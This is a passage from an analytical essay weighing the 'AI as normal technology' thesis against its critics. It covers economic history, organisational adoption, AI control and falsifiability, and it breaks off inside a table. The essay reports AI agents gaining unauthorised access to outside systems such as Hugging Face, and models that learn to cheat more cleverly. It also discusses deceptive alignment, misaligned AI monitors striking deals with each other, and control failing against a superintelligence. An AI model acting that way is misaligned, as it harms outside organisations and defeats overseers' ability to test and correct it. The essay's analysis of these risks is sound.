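Narayanan and Kapoor also use a much larger precedent, the Industrial Revolution. They compare their attempt to picture a world with advanced AI to trying to picture an industrial world when that revolution was just beginning. They say this would have been useful, though nobody could have foreseen computers. They use the same period to argue that work can change almost completely. Most jobs once involved manual labour, whereas people in factories now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines. They also recall the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of industrial cities, and the rise of socialism in response.

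Estimates of output per person show how large this change is. The economic historian Angus Maddison put the world average at about $440 a year in the year 1000, $670 in 1820 and $5,700 in 1998, all in 1990 dollars. Growth averaged about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 1.2% a year after it. Over a working life of 40 years, the first rate raises output per person by 2% and the second by about 60%. The early figures are rough, but the difference is too large to be an artefact.

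The change was slow as well as large. In Maddison's estimates for Britain, where industrialisation began, output per person grew by only about a third between 1700 and 1820, then nearly tripled by 1913. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a transformative technology can take generations to show its full effect.

Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution also makes "normal" a very broad term. The annual growth rate of output per person rose more than twentyfold during the Industrial Revolution. A second increase of that size would bring growth to about 28% a year, doubling output per person in less than three years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict this and would surely call it abnormal. But the comparison can't rule it out, because the growth that came with the Industrial Revolution had no precedent in the centuries before 1700.

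Alexander tries to get a date from the comparison. Industrialisation and electrification were 50 to 100 years apart, so his self-described guess is that his opponents think the world beyond their forecast is about that far away. This reads too much into the analogy, which they offered to show how hard it is to predict later inventions.

If "normal" can include a change on this scale, the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI's effects will arrive, rather than how large they will eventually be. AI 2027 predicts that AI's impact will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept an enormous impact if it takes several decades. Speed matters because a parliament or a trade union can respond in more ways over thirty years than over three.

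Slow change could still end badly if people lost control. The Industrial Revolution gives Narayanan and Kapoor limited support on this point, because people remained in charge of factory machines, even though the machines injured workers and made some owners immensely powerful. Kokotajlo's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to act independently in the world to achieve goals, which factory machines lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that helps determine its own future. The deepest disagreement about the word "normal" is therefore over whether AI acts for itself, and economic growth rates can't resolve it.

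### "Nothing to see here"

Several readers have objected to the word "normal". Zuckerman sympathises with the thesis but worries that the word implies a technology that behaves in understandable ways. The columnist Ezra Klein was taken aback at how quickly people had come to treat AI as a normal part of life. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along". Cars and social media also had effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, they write, because the effects depended on how people used them. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan expected AI to disturb education, art and people's sense of identity before it disturbed most jobs.

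The same guide says the core of the thesis is its account of how technology affects society, from new methods to diffusion, rather than any particular effect. Anyone who shares that account accepts the thesis, which the guide calls "a very weak claim" and almost a tautology in many readers' minds. This answers the charge of complacency, but a claim that weak does not imply that change will take decades or that people will keep control. Those predictions need their own evidence. Kokotajlo could accept much of the causal account, and he told Narayanan that AI would be normal in some ways and not in others.

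### A singularity that has already happened

The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the choice between calling AI normal and calling it abnormal. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he starts from a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued that the "Singularity", the moment when technology moves beyond human prediction and control, had already happened. Shalizi identified it with the Industrial Revolution, which made technological growth unpredictable, disoriented whole societies, and overcame old limits of space and time. He joked that it was over by the end of 1918, but Farrell treats mechanisation, electrification, computers and AI as stages of one "Slow Singularity" that is still under way.

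On this view, the delay in David's study was partly political. New technology spreads slowly because it forces people to change how they live and work together, and they fight over which changes to allow and who should benefit. Farrell compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which he calls social technologies. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses complicated lives into categories on a form. Language models similarly condense the writing and pictures they learn from. Farrell therefore expects their main effects to come from changing relations among people.

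He adds that people already live with vast systems that no one fully controls. Markets and bureaucracies can crush individuals without any intent, and Shalizi wrote that they have a drive to expand but nothing that deserves to be called a purpose. This comparison is relevant to the dispute over whether AI acts for itself, because it shows that a system can depart from its makers' intentions without a mind or a plan. It is a weaker answer to Kokotajlo, who fears systems that can plan better than the people who might want to stop them. Markets and bureaucracies also depend on human participants, while a fully automated economy would not.

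Farrell says his position is not a compromise between the other two, though he finds it easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's. He gives no dates for AI's effects and admits that the social sciences are far from ready to predict them. His account is most useful on who gains and who loses while a technology spreads, which the other two essays treat briefly.

### Normal for the economy, abnormal for risk

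Thompson thinks AI's effect on the economy so far fits the history of technology, which he says normally includes financial bubbles, monopolies such as Standard Oil, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as in meatpacking and coal mining. But he regards AI's risks as abnormal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. He points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks such risks may require governments to stop companies from selling some products.

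In their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede an important point about their main precedent, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal doesn't have to redesign a factory or retrain staff. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their confidence about misuse separately on the balance between attack and defence, which they support with different historical cases.

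Computer security is the best case for the view that AI is a normal technology. Early internet worms gave attackers a large advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws gradually restored the balance between attackers and defenders, without a ban on powerful computers. For years, freely available programs have searched for security flaws faster than any person could, and defenders have made good use of them. The American government tried to restrict encryption software, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

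These cases show that a society can absorb some dangerous technologies without extraordinary controls. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because a software company can release a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders and track dangerous substances. But they also mention that after dynamite came into use, a wave of terrorist attacks helped bring about a lasting expansion of government surveillance in the United States.

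## Do organisations hold back unreliable AI? Grok in 2025 and the agent incidents of 2026

The history of computer security is about people who misuse technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about AI that causes unintended harm. That argument depends on how organisations adopt new systems.

"AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally, gathers power because power helps with the task, and finally uses up resources that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power in the first place. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the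 paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". In their view, an AI system has to prove reliable in minor uses before anyone trusts it with major ones, and this is a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

### Why firms might be careful

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason organisations avoid poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records partly explain how well they did.

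Those are only a few companies, and traffic is an unusually favourable case because everyone can see a crash and knows whose car was in it. The essay gives social media as a contrary example. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so a company suffers less for being careless. The essay also mentions two AI products that failed in ways their developers should have foreseen. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected, and apparently nobody had tested Google's Gemini image generator on historical figures.

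Rare faults also show up in minor uses only if there are enough uses. Suppose a fault appears at random once in 10,000 uses. A thousand test runs would have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a company would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Once the product handled a million requests a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day.

An AI system that behaved well only during tests would pass them no matter how many developers ran. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deceptive alignment and regard it as an important engineering problem. They note that developers can look for deception by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems.

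### Grok goes back into service

Alexander's counterexample is the Grok episode of July 2025. According to his AI Futures Project essay, X released an untested update of the chatbot with an instruction to "avoid political correctness". Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, including a graphic description of raping its parent company's chief executive. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Alexander points out that Grok had followed an instruction too literally, a fault that early tests are supposed to catch.

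Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that chatting on a social network is a minor use and that the failure did lead to a shutdown. But their argument also requires that the developer then fix the system properly or that others stop trusting it with serious work. Alexander doesn't say what Grok's developer, xAI, changed before relaunching it, so his account doesn't show how good the redesign was. Others do seem to have kept trusting Grok, since xAI won one of the Defense Department's AI contracts that same month. The department may still test Grok carefully before using it for anything important.

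One careless company doesn't show that most companies are careless, and a hospital would probably have reacted differently. Alexander's argument requires only a few such companies, though, because he expects the boldest ones to set the pace.

### Control without alignment

Even a careless company might avoid disaster if outside controls caught its system's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme approaches to safety. A company can rely on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI itself, or it can have a person approve every action. They think the second gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses to a less careful rival.

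They prefer methods between these extremes. Auditors can check a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it passes a set limit. Under the security principle of "least privilege", each program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make the system's actions reversible.

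Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making language models fit to sell, but they think a model often lacks the information to recognise harm. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same from a marketing department as from a fraudster, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and browsers.

Several imperfect controls can work well together. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. An AI system that could try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If its operators switched it off after the first blocked attempt, its chance would stay at one in 1,000. The operators' response to a warning therefore matters as much as the safeguards. If the safeguards were not independent, and any trick that beat one also beat the other two, one attempt in ten could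 succeed.

Alexander agrees that control is an important part of safety while AI is near human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. He also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited and passive as he takes his opponents to expect, but he doubts that it will. His premise, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will be more intelligent than people.

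### Spam filters and spies

Alexander explains why control would then fail with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. Precautions such as a good password and some care with email are enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad.

Alexander argues that everyday computer security rests on three assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would violate. The first is that defenders know for certain that some parts of their system, such as the spam filter, aren't working against them. The second is that attackers spend less on any one target than a state could. The third is that a hacker may escape justice for a while but can't overthrow the legal order that forbids hacking.

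However good the CIA's computer security is, the agency still has to consider whether some of its employees are Russian spies. Alexander thinks alignment plays the same role for AI as checking employees' loyalty does for the CIA. He would rather make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to attack people than try to stop one that does.

The comparison exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, because some of their controls are AI systems. They suggest using language models to judge whether proposed actions are safe, and having simpler, more reliable systems supervise more capable ones. Such supervisors help only if they are aligned with their operators. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each use a misaligned AI to defend against the other's, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Alexander concedes in a footnote that defence might be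 possible if not all AI systems were misaligned.

But intelligence services also limit each officer to the files he needs, a form of least privilege, rather than relying on loyalty alone. AI developers also have advantages that a spymaster lacks, because they can copy a suspect system, put it through the same situation thousands of times and examine its internals. Knowing that control would fail against a much more capable adversary also doesn't help anyone predict how soon such an adversary will exist, if it ever does.

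### The agents of 2026

The best evidence on whether companies control their own AI systems comes from incidents that happened a year after Alexander wrote. Newport recounts in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, based on company statements, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point.

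The companies did become more cautious afterwards. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing more unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

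The shelved release is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A system failed its tests, and its developer kept it from customers. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* also supports their view of incentives, arguing that the leading laboratories hold models back because they fear ruinous lawsuits. But it also notes that the American government has been reviewing proposed releases since June, so the companies' caution is not the only restraint.

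The break-in is much harder to reconcile with the original argument, which treats tests as the safe stage before a system gets access to anything important. Here, the tests harmed an outside company. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Safeguards lose much of their value when a company doesn't act on warning signs, because the agents can keep trying.

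Outsiders could do little to make up for this, because they learned of the problem late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company only partly admitted it at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse it had been than OpenAI had admitted. They have long warned that AI will kill everyone, so they have little reason to be charitable. But Olson, who criticises sensational accounts of the incident, also faults the company.

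### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

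Kapoor and Narayanan would still put additional investment into control rather than alignment. They say OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face incident by using existing control methods or following established norms of organisational governance. This is a good defence of control as a technique, but it undermines their earlier claim about organisations. If the methods existed and one of the world's leading AI companies did not use them, then careful adoption does not happen by itself. They largely accept this. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they warn that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

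Others doubt that known methods would be enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are. If that is true of AI agents, better control would make such incidents rarer but would not end them. Fortune (2026) questions OpenAI's plan to use AI models to monitor other models' written reasoning as a safeguard, because AI analysis of the July incident often missed key details.

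The technology newsletter Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face therefore couldn't use the leading American models to defend against the attack and had to use Chinese ones. In this case, Narayanan and Kapoor were right to warn in 2025 that making models useless for security work would leave defenders without help.

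### Will the next failure be small?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. On this view, society gets warnings from incidents it can survive and has time to act on them.

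Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much less reassured. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the Hugging Face incident developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

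Christiano's point about cheating matters for "shutdown and redesign" because a redesign that teaches a system to hide its fault would let it pass the next round of tests, and everyone would miss the next warning. He says this happens only sometimes. If it is rare, companies can learn from small failures, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but if it becomes common as models improve, a good record in minor uses will become less and less useful for predicting how a system will behave in major ones.

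Caution has often come late. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that a court effectively ended hydraulic gold mining in California only in 1884, after it had devastated the Sacramento Valley. Doctors had identified black lung by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the federal government didn't limit coal dust in American mines until 1969. By that standard, AI companies that paused within weeks reacted quickly. But the mining disasters were local, so miners and legislators could learn from them. Alexander fears that people will get "exactly one chance" with the most dangerous AI, and a series of small failures can't show that the next one will also be small.

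Kapoor and Narayanan say it is not yet clear whether the public reaction will change how companies behave, and they call this a test of their framework. In an early, mixed sign, Sam Altman argued for lighter regulation in an October interview with Politico, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, because the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

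## Could the normal-technology thesis be shown wrong?

Kapoor and Narayanan call the public reaction to the 2026 incidents a test of their framework, and so accept that the framework could fail. Taken together, the complaints of two critics, Alexander and Helens, amount to a charge that defenders of the thesis could reconcile it with almost anything that happens, though neither critic uses the word "unfalsifiable".

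### A forecast without dates

Alexander writes in the AI Futures Project essay that his team could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. He couldn't tell whether they thought it might come in 25 years or take 200. A forecaster who says only "decades" could go a very long time without having to admit a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own statements in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* support the charge that their thesis can't be shown wrong better than anything their critics wrote. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the forecasters' outlook. They call their thesis almost tautological, and they tell readers that a breakthrough announced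 tomorrow shouldn't make them more sceptical of the thesis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they doubt that evidence will ever settle the differences between the two camps.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to distrust dated forecasts. Forecasting platforms define milestones narrowly, often as exam results, to avoid arguments over whether an event has happened. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor think a machine could pass such a test without being able to replace a single professional.

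This objection is valid against poorly chosen questions, but other questions avoid it. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could have predicted, without describing any scenario, what share of American work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. That share would depend on human choices, but people already forecast election results, which also depend on human choices.

### Shifting goalposts

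One passage in the Knight essay makes it hard to say what would show the thesis wrong. A common definition of AGI is a single system that can do every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once machines take over a task, it loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. AGI in this sense keeps moving out of reach, so nobody could refute the thesis by waiting for it. A fixed list of tasks, such as those people did for pay in 2025, would solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might one day automate every task people do today, but they say human labour could still be needed. Helens asks what work would be left if energy were cheap and robots could do all the physical labour.

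Helens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of shifting the goalposts as chess experts once did. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0, but Kasparov won only 4–2. After Deep Blue won the rematch, Helens says, people dismissed chess as brute force and decided that real intelligence meant mastering Go or language. Levy's forecasts could be checked because he gave a date for the first and a score for the second. The comparison is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explained chess away long after the event but named forecasting and persuasion as tests in advance.

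Their prediction about high-stakes work is easier to reinterpret after the fact. In the guide, they responded to a survey showing that most American doctors used AI by saying that even high-risk professions consist mostly of mundane tasks. That is true, but anyone who classifies uses only after they spread can always call the fast-spreading ones mundane. They could prevent this by committing in advance to the list of about 50 kinds of risk-scoring software from their earlier research. If someone surveyed those uses again in 2030 and found modern AI methods in most of them, the prediction would have failed. Alexander, who thinks AI has bypassed such software, would want other uses on the list.

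The meaning of "normal" can also be stretched. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes chief executives who leave most big decisions to AI, and if the word can cover them, it excludes very little.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have staked

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, including predictions about forecasting and persuasion. They call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track", because regulators might not be able to stop a dangerous race if adoption were too fast. In the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

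Kapoor and Narayanan have also committed themselves elsewhere. Narayanan told Cotra what would change his mind, and both agreed that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that rapid and widespread job losses were unlikely, including the "white-collar bloodbath" that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had warned of.

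The table lists their main checkable claims. Those without a date come from the original essay of April 2025.

| Claim | What would count against it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events | AI clearly beats a trained team with simple tools on the same questions | Holding narrowly: the two are about level |
| The same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest | AI beats trained persuaders when listeners have a lot to lose | Untested at high stakes; AI is ahead when little is at stake |
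| "Slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Institutions quickly hand such decisions to modern AI | Mostly holding, but doctors consult AI much more |
| Automation of AI research will probably increase gradually, without one decisive moment | Research suddenly becomes several times faster | Holding: AI writes much more code, with no reported jump in overall pace |
| "An increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to AI control" | AI use grows while people spend less of their time supervising it | Plausible for programmers; no good general measure |
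| AI systems must prove reliable in minor uses before anyone gives them consequential ones | Organisations trust systems that failed earlier tests, or the tests themselves cause harm | Damaged by the agent incidents |
| General AI methods do not remove the need to code products by hand | Companies build reliable products with little hand-written code | Under strain in software |
| 2027 will look much like 2025 (September 2025) | AI visibly transforms society by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
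| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years (November 2025) | AI does nearly every job better before 2075 | Far from due |
| Rapid and widespread job losses are unlikely (May 2026) | Unemployment rises sharply across many occupations | Holding: US unemployment was below 5% in spring |
| Coding agents will not replace software engineers (June 2026) | AI companies stop needing human programmers | Holding |

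Five of the eleven claims in the table are holding so far, but some of the eleven would hold if either side were right. Alexander also expects AI research to speed up without a sudden jump, and Kokotajlo also expects most of life in 2027 to look like 2025. If both of those predictions come true, that would do little to show which side is right.

The claim that a growing share of work will involve AI control is close to true by definition. Anyone who uses AI has to tell it what to do and check the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that specifying a task may count as part of control, so that share will rise wherever AI use rises. Measuring how often supervisors overrule the AI, and whether they are right when they do, would be more informative.

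Helens calls the forecasting and persuasion claims testable and says events are already falsifying both. Her evidence on forecasting is a projection that AI will match top human forecasters by mid-2027, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a tie. On persuasion, she cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates, but the debates did not require anyone to act against their own interests. She also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whom a companion chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Those cases come much closer than the experiment to showing that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, but they don't show how large a part the chatbots played or whether a trained human would have been less persuasive.

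Helens has a stronger case on writing the code for products. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social networks use general AI models to choose posts, yet programmers still had to write up to a million lines of other code by hand. Helens replies that some companies now write very little code by hand and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of itself. She is right that AI can replace much of the hand coding, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that people have to decide what the product should do and make sure it works.

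The claim about software engineers is the most useful test for the next few years, because the two sides predict different outcomes. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028. But a company that would rather lose its programmers than its AI might keep both, so the two sides could still disagree about the thesis after an automated coder arrives.

### Two attempts at better measurement

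Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides can't settle their disagreement over predictions until researchers get better at measuring the present. One of their projects, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), began as a system for running AI agents through benchmarks more rigorously. In September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early-warning system that would identify when agents were capable enough to transform particular fields. They think agents must cross this threshold to have a large effect, but that crossing it isn't always sufficient. Once agents crossed it, the thesis would be harder to defend, because only barriers outside the technology could still delay the effect.

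HAL could give the thesis a start date for measuring adoption, which it now lacks. If the project found in 2028 that agents could reliably handle most routine insurance claims, Narayanan and Kapoor could predict that insurers would take at least ten years to hand most claims over to agents. They would be wrong if it took three. The guide gives no such interval for any field, and without one, knowing when agents crossed a threshold would not be enough to test the thesis.

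In their other method, the open-world evaluation, an evaluator gives an agent one long, realistic task, usually runs it only once, and describes in detail what the agent did. Kapoor and Narayanan say that ordinary benchmarks can't cover such tasks, partly because of the cost. Companies already publish informal versions of these evaluations. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, and Google had not reported checking whether the agents had copied one. It had also not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody else could check. The five still accepted the experiment as further evidence that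 agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 5% chance of passing a one-run test. If its developer makes 20 attempts and publishes the best one, the developer has a 64% chance of having at least one success to show. Google did not report how many practice runs it had made. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan want academics, nonprofits and governments to carry out such evaluations under agreed rules.

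Both projects measure what agents can do, while the economic part of the thesis is about how people use them. The projects would also be testing a view that their founders hold. One remedy would be the "adversarial collaborations" that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in the Knight essay's policy section, in which researchers with opposing views design studies together. If they and the AI Futures Project jointly set a threshold and a time limit, neither side could easily explain away the outcome.

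### A worldview and its predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay states a worldview instead of defending a proposition. They use "worldview" to mean a set of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, readings of the evidence and predictions that reinforce one another. A worldview usually loses support slowly, as its defenders have to explain away more and more failed predictions.

The chain from methods to diffusion is part of the thesis's worldview and contains no numbers. The thesis also predicts that transformation will take decades, and a few years of extremely fast economic growth could refute that prediction.

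The advice about breakthroughs makes more sense in context. Many readers had warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that they had never predicted a halt in AI's capabilities, only slow effects, and that one product release should not change anyone's mind in either direction. As a general rule, though, the advice conflicts with their footnote conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. Write *W* for the thesis being wrong and *R* for AI achieving self-improvement. Then

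P(*W*) = P(*W* | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*W* | not *R*) × (1 − P(*R*)).

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI self-improvement happens than if it doesn't. A breakthrough that makes self-improvement more likely, without changing either of those two probabilities, therefore makes the thesis more likely to be wrong. If, for example, the thesis is 50% likely to be wrong with self-improvement and 10% likely to be wrong without it, a breakthrough that raises the chance of self-improvement from 20% to 40% raises the chance that the thesis is wrong from 18% to 26%. An AI that clearly beat trained forecasters would also be a breakthrough, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said it would be evidence against their view.

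Their expectation of being wrong "wholesale" is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little. One could fail while the other survived. In September 2026 they admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, but they kept the rest of the framework. That was an honest correction, but enough such corrections could leave the thesis with no content even if no single one refuted it.

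### Do the forecasters meet the same standard?

The short-timeline forecasters publish dates and probabilities, so they do better than Narayanan and Kapoor by Alexander's standard. But between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI slipped by two years, and Lifland's slipped by four. Each slip was longer than the seven months that had passed, and if a forecast kept slipping that fast, its date would never arrive. In early 2026, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for an automated coder earlier.

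Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and anyone can still score the old forecasts. The AI Futures Project's first published model contained an error, which readers could identify because the model was explicit. Narayanan and Kapoor have given critics much less to check.

Probabilities do protect a forecaster from outright refutation. Lifland gives about a 50% chance that an automated coder will arrive by the start of 2031, while a sceptic might give 5%. If it arrives by then, the odds that Lifland is the better guide rise tenfold (0.50/0.05), but if it doesn't, they fall by only about half (0.50/0.95). His December 2025 forecast also left a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085, so even a wait of several decades would not strictly prove him wrong. It would still reduce his credibility by an amount anyone could calculate. Nobody can make that calculation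 for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they have given no probabilities.

Alexander doesn't quite meet his own standard either. In his essay, he puts the start of self-improvement two to ten years away, or 2035 at the latest, but he gives no probability for it. The broader belief that AI will eventually automate its own research and become superintelligent has no final date, so people who hold it could keep postponing the event indefinitely, just as Narayanan and Kapoor could keep calling each new use of AI mundane.

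*AI 2027* predicts a threefold speed-up of algorithmic progress at the leading company by January 2027. Outsiders will struggle to check this, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

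## What if one side is wrong? Preparing for AI risk under uncertainty

Governments have to decide now, before the two camps settle their disagreement, whether to license AI developers, restrict chip exports or let companies publish powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a dilemma in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because a defence against one future can make another more dangerous. Containing a superintelligence might mean giving a few authorities tight control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use ordinary AI for terrorism, cyberwar or exploitation. They think the best protection is to keep power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. They doubt a compromise would work.

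### A risk that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk by this definition. If an analyst puts its chance in the next decade at 10%, more measurement won't help much, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

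Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting a probability on existential risk from AI. They gave their reasons earlier, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model of how the event comes about. Forecasters have both for asteroid impacts, and astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement.

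Those judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published chart.

A good track record doesn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance, even if the true chance is one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that a flawless forecaster would get a better Brier score than hers. This assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still more than anyone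 will answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify restrictions. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 for this reason, since the supporters' arguments did not convince people who didn't already share the supporters' view of AI.

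### Four groups of measures

Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with three other ways to govern new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution require regulators to identify dangers before anyone uses the technology, which is hard with AI. Liability makes companies pay for harm afterwards, but it is often unclear who or what caused the harm. A resilient society prepares to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups.

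| Aim | Examples | Do they expect it to help in any future? |
|---|---|---|
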